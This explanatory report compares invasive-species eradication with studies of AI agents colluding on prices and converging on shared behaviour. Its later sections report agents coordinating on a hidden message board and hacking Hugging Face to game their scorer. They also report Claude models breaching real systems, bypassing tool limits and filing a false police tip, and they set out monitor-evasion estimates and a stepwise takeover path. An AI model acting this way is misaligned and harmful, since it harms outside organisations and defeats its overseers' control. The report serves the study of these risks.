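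The northern giant hornet, which can destroy a honeybee colony within hours, reached Washington State in 2019. State entomologists trapped live hornets, attached radio tags to them and followed them to a nest in October 2020. The nest contained nearly 200 queens, many of which might otherwise have left to start new colonies. The state destroyed three more nests in 2021. In December 2024, after three years without a confirmed sighting, state and federal officials declared the species eradicated from the United States.

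Members of the public supplied about half of the confirmed detections in Washington, helped greatly by the insect's size and alarming appearance. The population may also have been too small and inbred to last, but a single nest held so many queens that waiting to find out would have been very risky.

### Slowing the spongy moth

The spongy moth, whose caterpillars strip the leaves from oaks and other trees, escaped from a house near Boston in the late 1860s. Massachusetts began a campaign to eradicate it in 1890, and the moth grew scarce, but the legislature stopped funding the campaign in 1900. The moth recovered and has since spread through much of the eastern United States.

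The US Forest Service and the affected states no longer try to eradicate the moth from this whole area. Their Slow the Spread programme works in a band of land just ahead of the main population. It was tested in the 1990s and became national in 2000. Staff set tens of thousands of scented traps to locate new colonies, then treat most of the colonies with an artificial version of the female's scent, which keeps males from finding mates. The programme costs roughly $10 million a year and has cut the rate of spread from about 21 kilometres a year to less than half that.

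An Allee effect helps the programme. Males in a small colony have trouble finding females, and Pluess and colleagues cite a study of the advancing edge of the moth's range which found that colonies below a critical size cannot persist. Crews can therefore eliminate a colony by reducing it below that size, without killing every moth.

Slowing a species' spread delays the damage but doesn't eliminate the species. If the moth advanced 8 kilometres a year instead of 21, it would reach a forest 210 kilometres away in about 26 years instead of 10. The forest's owners would gain 16 years without damage, but the spending has to continue for as long as people want the delay.

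### Screwworm and the barrier in Panama

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. A female usually mates only once, so she leaves no offspring if her mate is sterile. From the 1950s, the US Department of Agriculture bred screwworms in factories, sterilized them with radiation and released them from aircraft in such numbers that wild females mostly met sterile males. After clearing the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954, the programme removed the fly from Florida and the rest of the US south-east by 1959.

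The south-western states were harder to keep clear because flies kept arriving from Mexico. In 1972 the United States recorded about 95,000 cases. The two governments therefore worked together, and by the early 2000s they and the countries of Central America had driven the fly back to eastern Panama. The land there is narrow enough for aircraft to maintain a permanent barrier of sterile flies, which costs about $15 million a year. The barrier did not have to stop every fly, as long as people could deal with those that got through. When screwworms appeared among deer in the Florida Keys in 2016, officials eradicated them within about six months by releasing sterile flies.

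The barrier then failed. Panama went from about 25 recorded cases a year to more than 6,500 in 2023. The fly moved north through Central America and reached southern Mexico in late 2024. By then, a Mexican factory that had once produced up to 500 million sterile flies a week had closed, and the remaining plant in Panama could produce only about 100 million.

On 3 June 2026, *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States* (USDA APHIS, 2026) announced a case in a three-week-old calf in southern Texas. A USDA official said that every model had predicted the fly would arrive in 2025 and that the government's work had delayed it. Within days, AP (2026) reported two more cases hundreds of miles apart. *Here's where things stand with New World screwworm in Texas* (Vasquez, 2026) reported eight cases by 12 June, and *New World screwworm in Texas* (Kite, 2026) reported 15 in two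 states by 22 June, all in domestic animals. The government was releasing millions of sterile flies, but *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas* (Birenbaum, 2026) reported that both parties agreed the country was producing far too few.

By 12 November, the total had risen to 128 cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona after a sharp increase in the autumn (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations across Texas*). This is far below the numbers of 1972, but the fly is spreading again in a country that had kept it out, apart from brief outbreaks, for more than 40 years. The barrier cost $15 million a year, a small sum compared with the US cattle industry's value of $113 billion (ABC News, 2026, *What to know about the New World screwworm fly*). While the barrier worked, it also removed the main reason for keeping spare factories, which people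 needed as soon as it failed.

### Eradicating, containing or living with a species

Eradicating a species costs a lot up front and might fail, while containing it costs less each year but must continue indefinitely. Living with the species costs nothing at first, but the damage continues. To choose among these options, people have to estimate how much eradication would cost, how likely it is to work and how soon the species would return.

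The cost of eradication usually rises more slowly than the area. In the 141 programmes for which Tobin and colleagues had adequate figures, a tenfold increase in area multiplied the cost by about 2.6. Their equation gives roughly $560,000 for one square kilometre and $3.8 million for 100, in 2005 dollars. Each tenfold increase also lowered the odds of success by a factor of 1.3, so a programme with an 80% chance of success on one square kilometre would have about a 70% chance on 100. Area accounted for only about half of the variation in cost. These programmes targeted insects, which people can often treat from the air. For the Californian weeds, the chance of success fell much more steeply with area.

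Suppose people could try to eradicate a species for $10 million or contain it for $1 million a year. At a 4% interest rate, containing it forever costs the equivalent of $25 million today. If successful eradication would be permanent, and people would go back to containment after a failed attempt, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 40%, because 40% of $25 million is $10 million.

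Eradication quickly becomes less worthwhile if the species can return. If it had a 2% chance of returning each year, after which containment would have to resume, success would save only about $16.7 million, and an attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeded 60%. At a 6% annual chance of return, even certain success would only just repay the cost. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* accordingly ranks the ability to prevent further entry as the most important condition for eradication, above the size of the infestation.

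Doubling the width of a circular infestation quadruples the area that an eradication crew has to search but only doubles the boundary that a containment crew has to guard. Containment therefore becomes cheaper relative to eradication as an infestation grows, and it is cheaper still where the boundary crosses a narrow strip of land, such as eastern Panama.

Some programmes greatly reduce an infestation without eradicating it. In the Carolinas, witchweed, a parasite of maize and other crops, once occurred across 20,000 square kilometres. After 45 years and more than $250 million, the government had reduced it to light infestations on 2,800 hectares, a fall of more than 99.8%. Rejmánek and Pitcairn call this a successful containment. If the programme had stopped there, the remaining plants could have spread again, as the spongy moth did after 1900, and undone most of the gain. EPPO's checklist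 for planning an eradication therefore includes whether there is enough money to finish the programme.

Rejmánek and Pitcairn think that biological control may be the only effective long-term method for weeds that cover more than 10,000 hectares. It means releasing an insect or disease that attacks the weed. People would then live with a smaller population of the weed. However, the insect or disease is usually another introduced species and might attack other plants.

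### When to stop searching

At the end of an eradication campaign, people find nothing and have to decide whether nothing is left. Suppose they think it equally likely that survivors remain or that the species is gone, and that each survey has a 30% chance of finding survivors if there are any. The chance that survivors remain after a number of clean surveys follows from Bayes' rule:

1. If survivors remain, one survey misses them with probability 0.7, and n independent surveys all miss them with probability 0.7ⁿ.
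2. If the species is gone, every survey is clean.
3. Because the two possibilities began equally likely, the chance that survivors remain after n clean surveys is 0.7ⁿ/(0.7ⁿ + 1).

After one survey that finds nothing, the chance that the target population is still present is 41%. It falls to 5.5% after eight such surveys in a row and 3.9% after nine, so getting it below 5% takes nine. The number of surveys needed depends heavily on how reliably each one detects a remaining population.

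| Chance that one survey finds survivors | Clean surveys needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 3 |

The number of clean surveys needed also depends on how likely the campaign was to leave survivors. With a 30% chance of detection, a 90% chance of survivors would require 15 clean surveys, while a 10% chance would require three.

All these figures assume that each survey is a fresh chance to find whatever is left. Suppose instead that in one out of ten cases where survivors remain, they are somewhere the surveys never look. Starting from even odds, no number of clean surveys could then reduce the chance of survivors below about 9%. Only a different search method could lower it further. Seeds in the soil are a common example of survivors that surveys miss. Panetta (2011), in *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes*, therefore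 bases estimates of how long a programme must run on how long the seeds can survive, as well as on the infested area and each year's detections.

Waiting can make survivors easier to find. After poisoning rats on an island, conservationists wait up to two years before declaring success, because any survivors will have bred to detectable numbers by then. This works if the rats cannot leave the island. On a mainland, survivors might spread beyond the search area during the wait.

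The 5% limit is arbitrary. A better rule is to keep surveying as long as the next survey costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a survey costs $50,000 and finding survivors now would avoid $10 million in damage. After nine clean surveys, there is a 3.9% chance that survivors remain, and a tenth survey has a 30% chance of finding them if they do. Multiplying these chances by $10 million makes the tenth survey worth about $116,000. People should stop after 12 clean surveys, because another would be worth about $41,000, less than it costs. If the damage at stake were $1 million, they should stop after five.

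A species seen again after an eradication campaign may have survived because people stopped too soon, or it may have arrived again. The Mediterranean fruit fly has repeatedly reappeared in California, and researchers disagree about whether the flies are new arrivals or descendants of survivors. People need better searches if the flies survived, and stricter controls on imported fruit if they arrived again. Tobin and colleagues generally treat a reappearance as a new invasion if suitable surveys have found nothing for two or three times the species' normal generation time.

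## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Unlike seaweeds and screwworms, AI agents can anticipate what others of their kind will do. Their expectations of one another may lead them to cause harm together even if they exchange no messages. Experiments can help distinguish this from coincidence, because researchers control what each agent sees and can run the same group many times. Economists have done much of this work by letting agents set prices in simulated markets.

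### Sellers that keep prices high

These markets have two benchmark prices. At the competitive price, no seller can earn more by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximizes the sellers' combined profit, but it is hard to maintain because each seller can earn more by undercutting the others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers, a cost of 1.00 per unit, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. If all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period. If one then cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each.

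In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that copies of a simple learning program called Q-learning could keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs learned to punish a rival's price cut for a few periods and then return to the high price. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so economists doubted that many businesses would use them.

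In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced Q-learning with GPT-4, a language model that needs no such training. Two agents saw each other's past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written for themselves. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and did not suggest collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer program.

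Across 42 runs of 300 periods, the agents consistently charged more than the competitive price, which is 1.47 with two sellers. How much more they charged depended on the wording of their instructions. Agents whose instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more charged about 1.69 on average by the end. Agents without that reminder earned close to the monopoly profit. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the average price was 1.79, compared with a monopoly price of 1.92.

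### Tacit coordination or habit?

High prices count as tacit coordination if each seller keeps its price up because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut. To test for this, Fish and colleagues reset their simulations to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. The agents also tended to lower their prices for several periods after a rival did, so they had some reason to expect retaliation.

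This is good evidence that expectations can keep prices high, but it does not show how much of the original effect is due to expectations. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

High prices can also arise without such expectations. Some economists argue that Q-learning programs may charge high prices because they experiment too little to discover that a price cut would raise their profits. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found high prices with an even simpler learning rule called UCB, which learns only from its own profits. In a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, two UCB sellers were still at 0.93 after ten million periods, on a scale where 0 is the cost of the product and 1 is the highest price allowed. When a UCB seller faced a different learning program, PPO, the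 figure was 0.25. One possible explanation is correlated behaviour, in which two copies of the same rule tend to change prices together, so neither learns what it would gain by undercutting the other.

### Copies that share a starting point

Correlated behaviour is easier to see in Lee's experiment, which used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran each combination of sellers 20 times, for 200 periods each time, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50, before they had seen any rival's price.

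The next table gives average results for the last 50 periods. The final column is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers captured.

| Sellers | Average price | Extra profit captured |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

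The GPT markets are the most relevant to harm without coordination. The sellers in each market were four copies of one model. In 14 of the 20 runs, the price drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, well above the monopoly price that a cartel would have charged. The sellers lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have by competing. They had no plan to overcharge. Their notes contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, and words such as "cooperate" or "coordinate" appeared in only 0.5% of the notes.

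Four of the 20 Gemini markets also failed in this way. Prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00, which left each seller with less than half the competitive profit. The agents still described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, so their descriptions are weak evidence of how they reached the result.

In the other Gemini markets and the Claude markets, prices first fell and then settled near the monopoly level. After the first 30 periods, these models responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price only about a fifth of the time. This weak retaliation suggests that shared habits, as well as expectations, helped keep prices high. But Lee switched off the models' reasoning or set it to the minimum, and models that reason at length might take their rivals into account more.

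### Sellers that undercut one another

Agents also often fail to keep prices high. Half of Lee's DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after agents repeatedly undercut each other by one cent. DeepSeek's agents mentioned undercutting in 68% of their notes, compared with 13% for Claude's.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how differences between sellers affect prices. Two agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, charged 22% more than the competitive price when told to maximize long-term profit. The premium was only 10% if one agent was short-sighted, and 7% if one had less information about past prices. When a language-model agent faced a Q-learning program, the pair never sustained high prices. A difference in size between two versions of the same model hardly mattered, however, because the smaller model followed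 the larger one's lead.

Prices were also closer to the competitive level when there were more sellers. Three agents charged 36% more than that level, four charged 11% more, and five charged 3% more. In terms of the competition models, sellers that want the same customers strongly constrain one another. This protects customers unless the sellers learn to restrain their rivalry, which became harder with four or five of them.

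Mixing models from different companies is a less reliable protection. Lee's market with one seller from each company ended close to the competitive price on average, but two Gemini and two Claude sellers together earned more extra profit than sellers in markets with only one of those models. Across all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less profitable than markets with four copies of one model. The results for particular mixtures are uncertain because none remains statistically significant after correction for the number tested.

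The information agents see may matter as much as the models they use. Bichler and colleagues gave some agents a full history of every seller's prices. When these agents faced one another, they kept prices high, and customers received 15% of the value that the market created. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results and changed their pricing every 25 or 50 periods. Their prices fell close to cost, and customers received 95% of the value. In a separate test, hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price increase. We would expect these results if the high prices depended on tacit coordination, which fails when agents cannot predict one another.

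Hiding prices did not always restore competition. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's price worked out from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. It followed the rival's price upwards, stayed just below it and earned 71% of the profit. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed markets only once, so the result does not show how often this happens.

### Agreement by chance and by shared bias

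Agents can also come to act alike by copying one another. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) studied this with a naming game, in which copies of GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly meet in random pairs. One agent chooses a name for an object and the other remembers it. The agents get no reward for agreeing, and no name is correct, but the group usually settles on a single one.

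Tanaka explains this with a model in which each agent has a probability of using each name:

1. The speaker picks a name at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The listener shifts its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the name it heard.
3. The listener is now slightly more likely to use that name when it speaks, so an accidental choice can spread through the group.

In a small group, luck largely decides which name wins. A larger group averages out the luck, so a slight preference that all the agents share becomes decisive. With two names that start out equally common, the preferred one wins with a probability of about

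1/(1 + exp(−mNh/α)).

Here N is the number of agents, m is the number of names in each message and h is the strength of the shared preference. These symbols are unrelated to those in the competition models. If m is 1, α is 0.5 and h is 0.01, an agent with no other reason to choose picks the preferred name 50.25% of the time. The preferred name then wins about 54% of the time in a group of eight, 88% in a group of 100 and almost always in a group of 800. Tanaka found the same pattern with GPT-4o agents choosing between "dog" and "cat". The winner varied between runs with eight agents, but "cat" won consistently with 800.

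A preference this slight would be very hard to find by testing one agent, because distinguishing 50.25% from an even split at the usual level of statistical significance would take roughly 150,000 independent choices. Tests of small groups could therefore miss how a large group will behave. Crawley and Tanaka give a similar warning about takeoff, but here group size matters even though the agents do not work together on anything.

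The agents in the naming game communicate, but they neither make an agreement nor predict what others will do. Their behaviour is closest to correlated behaviour, except that cutting off their messages would stop it from spreading. Choosing between arbitrary names is also very different from making a decision with consequences. Agents with a task to complete, or with access to the facts, might be less likely to copy one another.

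*SCARCE* (2026) describes coding agents that negotiated with one another over repeated runs. Their behaviour drifted visibly, but the phrasing of their private reasoning barely changed. A monitor that looked only for unusual wording could miss this kind of drift.

### Competing for attention and belief

*The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulates AI and human accounts competing for attention on a video platform. The experiments on prices and names, by contrast, leave people out or reduce them to a formula for demand. The main version has 10 AI accounts and 20 human ones, all of them small neural networks rather than language models or real people. Each account posts a number from 0 to 9, representing a position on a disputed issue. Over 1,000 generations, the simulation favours posting strategies that attract views, and accounts can change their beliefs in response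 to what they see.

Bossens and colleagues gave the AI accounts different advantages and measured the accounts' share of views and how many simulated people adopted the extreme belief 0.

| AI accounts' advantages | Views going to AI | People with belief 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 5% |
| Post twice as often | 49% | 5% |
| Favoured by recommendations | 68% | 4% |
| Both of these, faster evolution and fixed random beliefs | 81% | 10% |
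| Beliefs fixed at 0, no other advantage | 34% | 48% |
| All the advantages, with beliefs fixed at 0 | 84% | 49% |

The AI accounts took most of the attention without a common message, but largely because of the advantages the researchers gave them. Ten accounts that post twice as often as 20 others produce half of all posts, and in the simulation they received 49% of the views. The simulation does not show how AI systems would get recommendations to favour them.

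In the simulation, persuading people to adopt one particular belief depended almost entirely on the AI accounts sharing it. Their other advantages added only one percentage point. A shared belief could come from a plan or from a common flaw in training, and the simulation does not distinguish between the two. AI accounts with different beliefs may still have influenced people by moving them towards positions other than 0.

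The effect on beliefs nearly disappeared in a larger version with 100 AI accounts and 200 human ones. When the AI accounts had every advantage, they still received 79% of the views, but only 12% of the simulated people held belief 0, compared with 10% when the AI accounts had no advantage. Bossens and colleagues attribute this to people hearing from many more sources. In the small version, the share holding belief 0 rose as high as 85% when people let only a few accounts influence them.

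### How much coordination the agents needed

The experiments can be sorted by the four grades of coordination, although several do not fit neatly into one.

| Experiment | Agents | Contact between agents | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bichler and colleagues, UCB | Two copies of a learning rule | None that the rule uses | Correlated behaviour |
| Lee | Four sellers, four models | Past prices | Correlated at the start, perhaps tacit later |
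| Tanaka | Up to 800 copies of one model | Names | Correlated behaviour, spread by contact |
| Bossens and colleagues | 10 or 100 simulated AI accounts | Public posts | Correlated when they share a belief |
| Fish and colleagues | Two sellers, one model | Past prices | Tacit coordination, at least in part |
| Keppo and colleagues | Two to five sellers | Past prices | Tacit coordination where prices stay high |
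| *SCARCE* | Negotiating coding agents | Messages | Explicit coordination |

No experiment in the table shows harm from fully independent action. Most of the agents are copies of one model or do the same job. The best-understood pricing cases involve tacit coordination, although people often give the pricing studies as their first example of AI systems causing harm without an agreement. Lee's GPT markets and the two UCB sellers are better evidence that harm doesn't require coordination. In both cases, the harm is a high price, which customers could escape by buying elsewhere or not at all.

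The pricing agents were also mostly following their owners' instructions to make a profit. They resemble the obedient companies in Critch's production web more than systems that take resources for their own goals.

### An incumbent that can respond

None of these experiments tests whether many AI systems can displace an incumbent that can respond. The simulated markets leave out the human managers who used to set prices. The simulated people on the video platform can change what they post, but they cannot limit how often AI accounts post, change the recommendations or close the platform. In the runs with all the AI advantages, they also adapt only a fifth as fast as the AI accounts.

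Bichler and colleagues come closest to testing displacement, in markets where one language-model agent competes with one older pricing program. Over 2,000 periods, the agent earned 71–72% of the profit against each of four such programs without help from other agents, mainly by finding profitable lower prices while the program was still learning. But another program did much better against a language-model agent. It used the agent's prices to calculate what every possible price would have earned, stayed just below the agent's price, and took 71% of the profit in a run of 300 periods. Whether the older program lost its position therefore depended on how much information it had and how quickly it could use it.

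An experiment with a single newcomer cannot show whether several weak ones would have a larger combined effect. To test that, researchers could give a team of people a set of roles, such as approving loans, buying supplies and checking accounts, along with the power to exclude any agent. They could then introduce agents with different unauthorized goals, first one kind at a time and then all together, with and without a message channel. The competition models predict that the team could keep its roles when facing each kind alone but lose them when facing all the kinds together. Researchers would also have to test whether the team could take back any roles it lost.

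## Observations of AI systems in use

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone on a test of hacking ability. In an accident in July 2026, about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other evidence from 2026 is closer to the uncoordinated case because it concerns agents that misbehaved in separate runs and people who let AI assistants make personal decisions for them.

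### From a request for help to an attack

The most detailed account of the incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

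In the test, each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be used to break in. One agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could read it.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, late evening | The agent posts its request |
| 3 hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
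| 6 hours later | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 9 July, morning | A second agent with the same task takes over the work and starts assigning jobs to others |
| 10 July | Some agents start trying to reach private data at Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents switch to the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running at once, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |

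By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When the attack began, 533 agents were already using the message board, and more than 90% of them joined in.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that the automatic scorer would reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. METR looked at the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results.

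Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did so.

These findings have several limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The transcripts were so long that METR had to use AI agents to read most of them. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. It also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents in the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances.

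### Why separate agents began to coordinate

At first, the agents' behaviour was correlated. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one experimental model. Many were stuck in the same way, looked for similar shortcuts in the same places, and came across one another's messages there. Other agents had started a different message board about five hours before the main one, whose founder did not know about the earlier board. Correlated behaviour therefore turned into explicit coordination at least twice within a day.

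AI systems may coordinate even if nobody has connected them. If a thousand copies of a model have the same reason to look for a way around a barrier, they may find the same gap and come into contact with one another. METR also saw agents immediately understand messages from one another that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because they were similar systems working on similar tasks.

The incident is also evidence about why AI systems would cooperate. Carlsmith suggested that they might share long-term goals or make deals. These agents shared a short-term interest, since a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. But some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and explicit trades made up a very small part of the messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorized communication to multi-agent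 training, in which the company had taught models to work together on shared tasks. If that is right, developers may be able to train agents not to communicate this way, but they also have a commercial reason to keep agents good at teamwork.

Conditions at OpenAI were unusually favourable to coordination. One company had launched the agents at about the same time, on the same test, with enough computing power for many to run for days. A bank's agent and a logistics company's agent would have less in common and fewer ways to communicate. Even at OpenAI, most agents did not join the message board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 that did were at most 6% of the total.

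The agents gained unauthorized access to computers, but they did not displace people from any role. They were also not an established population in the ecological sense. Their numbers rose when OpenAI launched more of them, and activity on the board fell after many of them stopped running.

The agents coordinated before they attacked, so the incident cannot show how much harm they would have done separately. METR thinks the group reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It is less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since agents also duplicated work, ignored one another's requests to pause and overwrote one another's files.

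### Warnings before July

Agents had used a message board before the one of 8 July. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on 12 May. In late May, a team inside the company saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who later led the security response did not know how significant this was.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an internal system to fail. OpenAI rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, new agents had a board running again, because they still had a reason to communicate and at least one way to do it.

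Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI began its own investigation on 19 July, after another alert. The software developer Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

OpenAI began the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity 68 days after the first known note. The company says that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors did not run on these tests. The estimate also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used the investigation period to improve the monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behaviour.

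### Two readings of the incident

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, considers the incident far more serious than earlier cases of AI systems cheating on tests. Six months before, the typical public example was a single agent that altered a test or looked up an answer. Cotra's impression is that the incident went more than halfway from such cases to a full AI takeover beginning inside an AI company. Cotra expects that within about six months, leading agents will be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside such a company.

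From there, Cotra describes a possible path to takeover:

1. The hidden agents recruit newer and more capable models, and interfere with the systems meant to detect them.
2. The company hands more of its work to AI agents, including the development of future models.
3. The hidden group gains effective control of the company.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on the company's systems, and the group can then seize power by force.

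On this path, a coordinated group takes advantage of a gradual handover that nobody planned. Cotra's comparison is also more about the agents' motives and willingness to cooperate than about any power they held in July. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and none of the four steps had happened.

OpenAI attributes the incident to four more ordinary causes: a habit of cheating, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. The agents also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its customers. The company later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency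 to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. On this reading, the incident was a failure of training and supervision that the company can correct.

A hundredfold reduction in rule-breaking agents may still leave too many. If 2% of 50,000 agents would otherwise break the rules, ten still would, and a single message was enough to start the board in July. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company wrongly treats the problem as mostly routine. However, OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

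The two readings differ mainly in what they predict. Both are consistent with agents that were trying to get a good score, not to control anyone. Such agents could still be dangerous if the easiest way to get a good score were to control the people or systems that award it.

### Agents inside AI companies in early 2026

In early 2026, before the incident, METR examined the possibility of hidden agents by studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It used the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

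The agents were again trying to finish a task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that agents have a reason to take more computing power, because they usually have a limited amount and their training rewards apparent success. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access, and told it to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs because of poor judgement. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, an agent that cannot earn or take enough to pay for another agent has a success rate of zero, and a population of such agents would shrink. But four runs of one AI system are weak evidence, and the agents might do better at stealing computing power than at earning money.

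A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, looking for ways a misaligned model could avoid the company's monitoring. The researcher estimated that such a model could probably take any one forbidden action undetected, but that the company would catch it within days, or weeks at most, because achieving anything important would take many actions. The OpenAI incident suggests that this estimate may be optimistic for companies whose monitors do not cover all their agents. OpenAI staff had also seen some of the activity and let the tests continue.

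### Agents that misbehaved separately

Several incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are closer to examples of harm without coordination. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking task in 43 separate runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of them the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Similar misconduct in about a fifth of the runs is what correlated behaviour would produce, but it does not prove that the runs were independent. METR cites the institute's report on this incident when it notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

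Shared conditions can have the same effect as a shared flaw. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused one of the cases in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

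The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four. This suggests that such incidents were rare, but the risk can't be calculated as four in 481 million, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so most of those agents had no opportunity to do the same thing.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious conduct. Claude models exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data and bypassed limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal.

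Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when, on 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip went into the police's spam, and no detective acted on it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

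One false tip is a nuisance, but if thousands of agents each sent a few, detectives might have to stop using the tip form, even though no agent intended that or knew about the others.

The delays matter more than the damage in these cases, because they show how long separate misconduct can continue before anyone responds.

| Conduct | When it happened | When the company recognized it |
|---|---|---|
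| First known note between OpenAI agents | 12 May | One team saw similar activity in late May; full investigation from 19 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July |
| Unauthorized access by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August |
| False police tip | 18 July | About two months later |

None of these agents was multiplying. A population growing 10% a week would have become about 17 times larger in the roughly seven months before Anthropic found the January case.

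### AI assistants and people's own decisions

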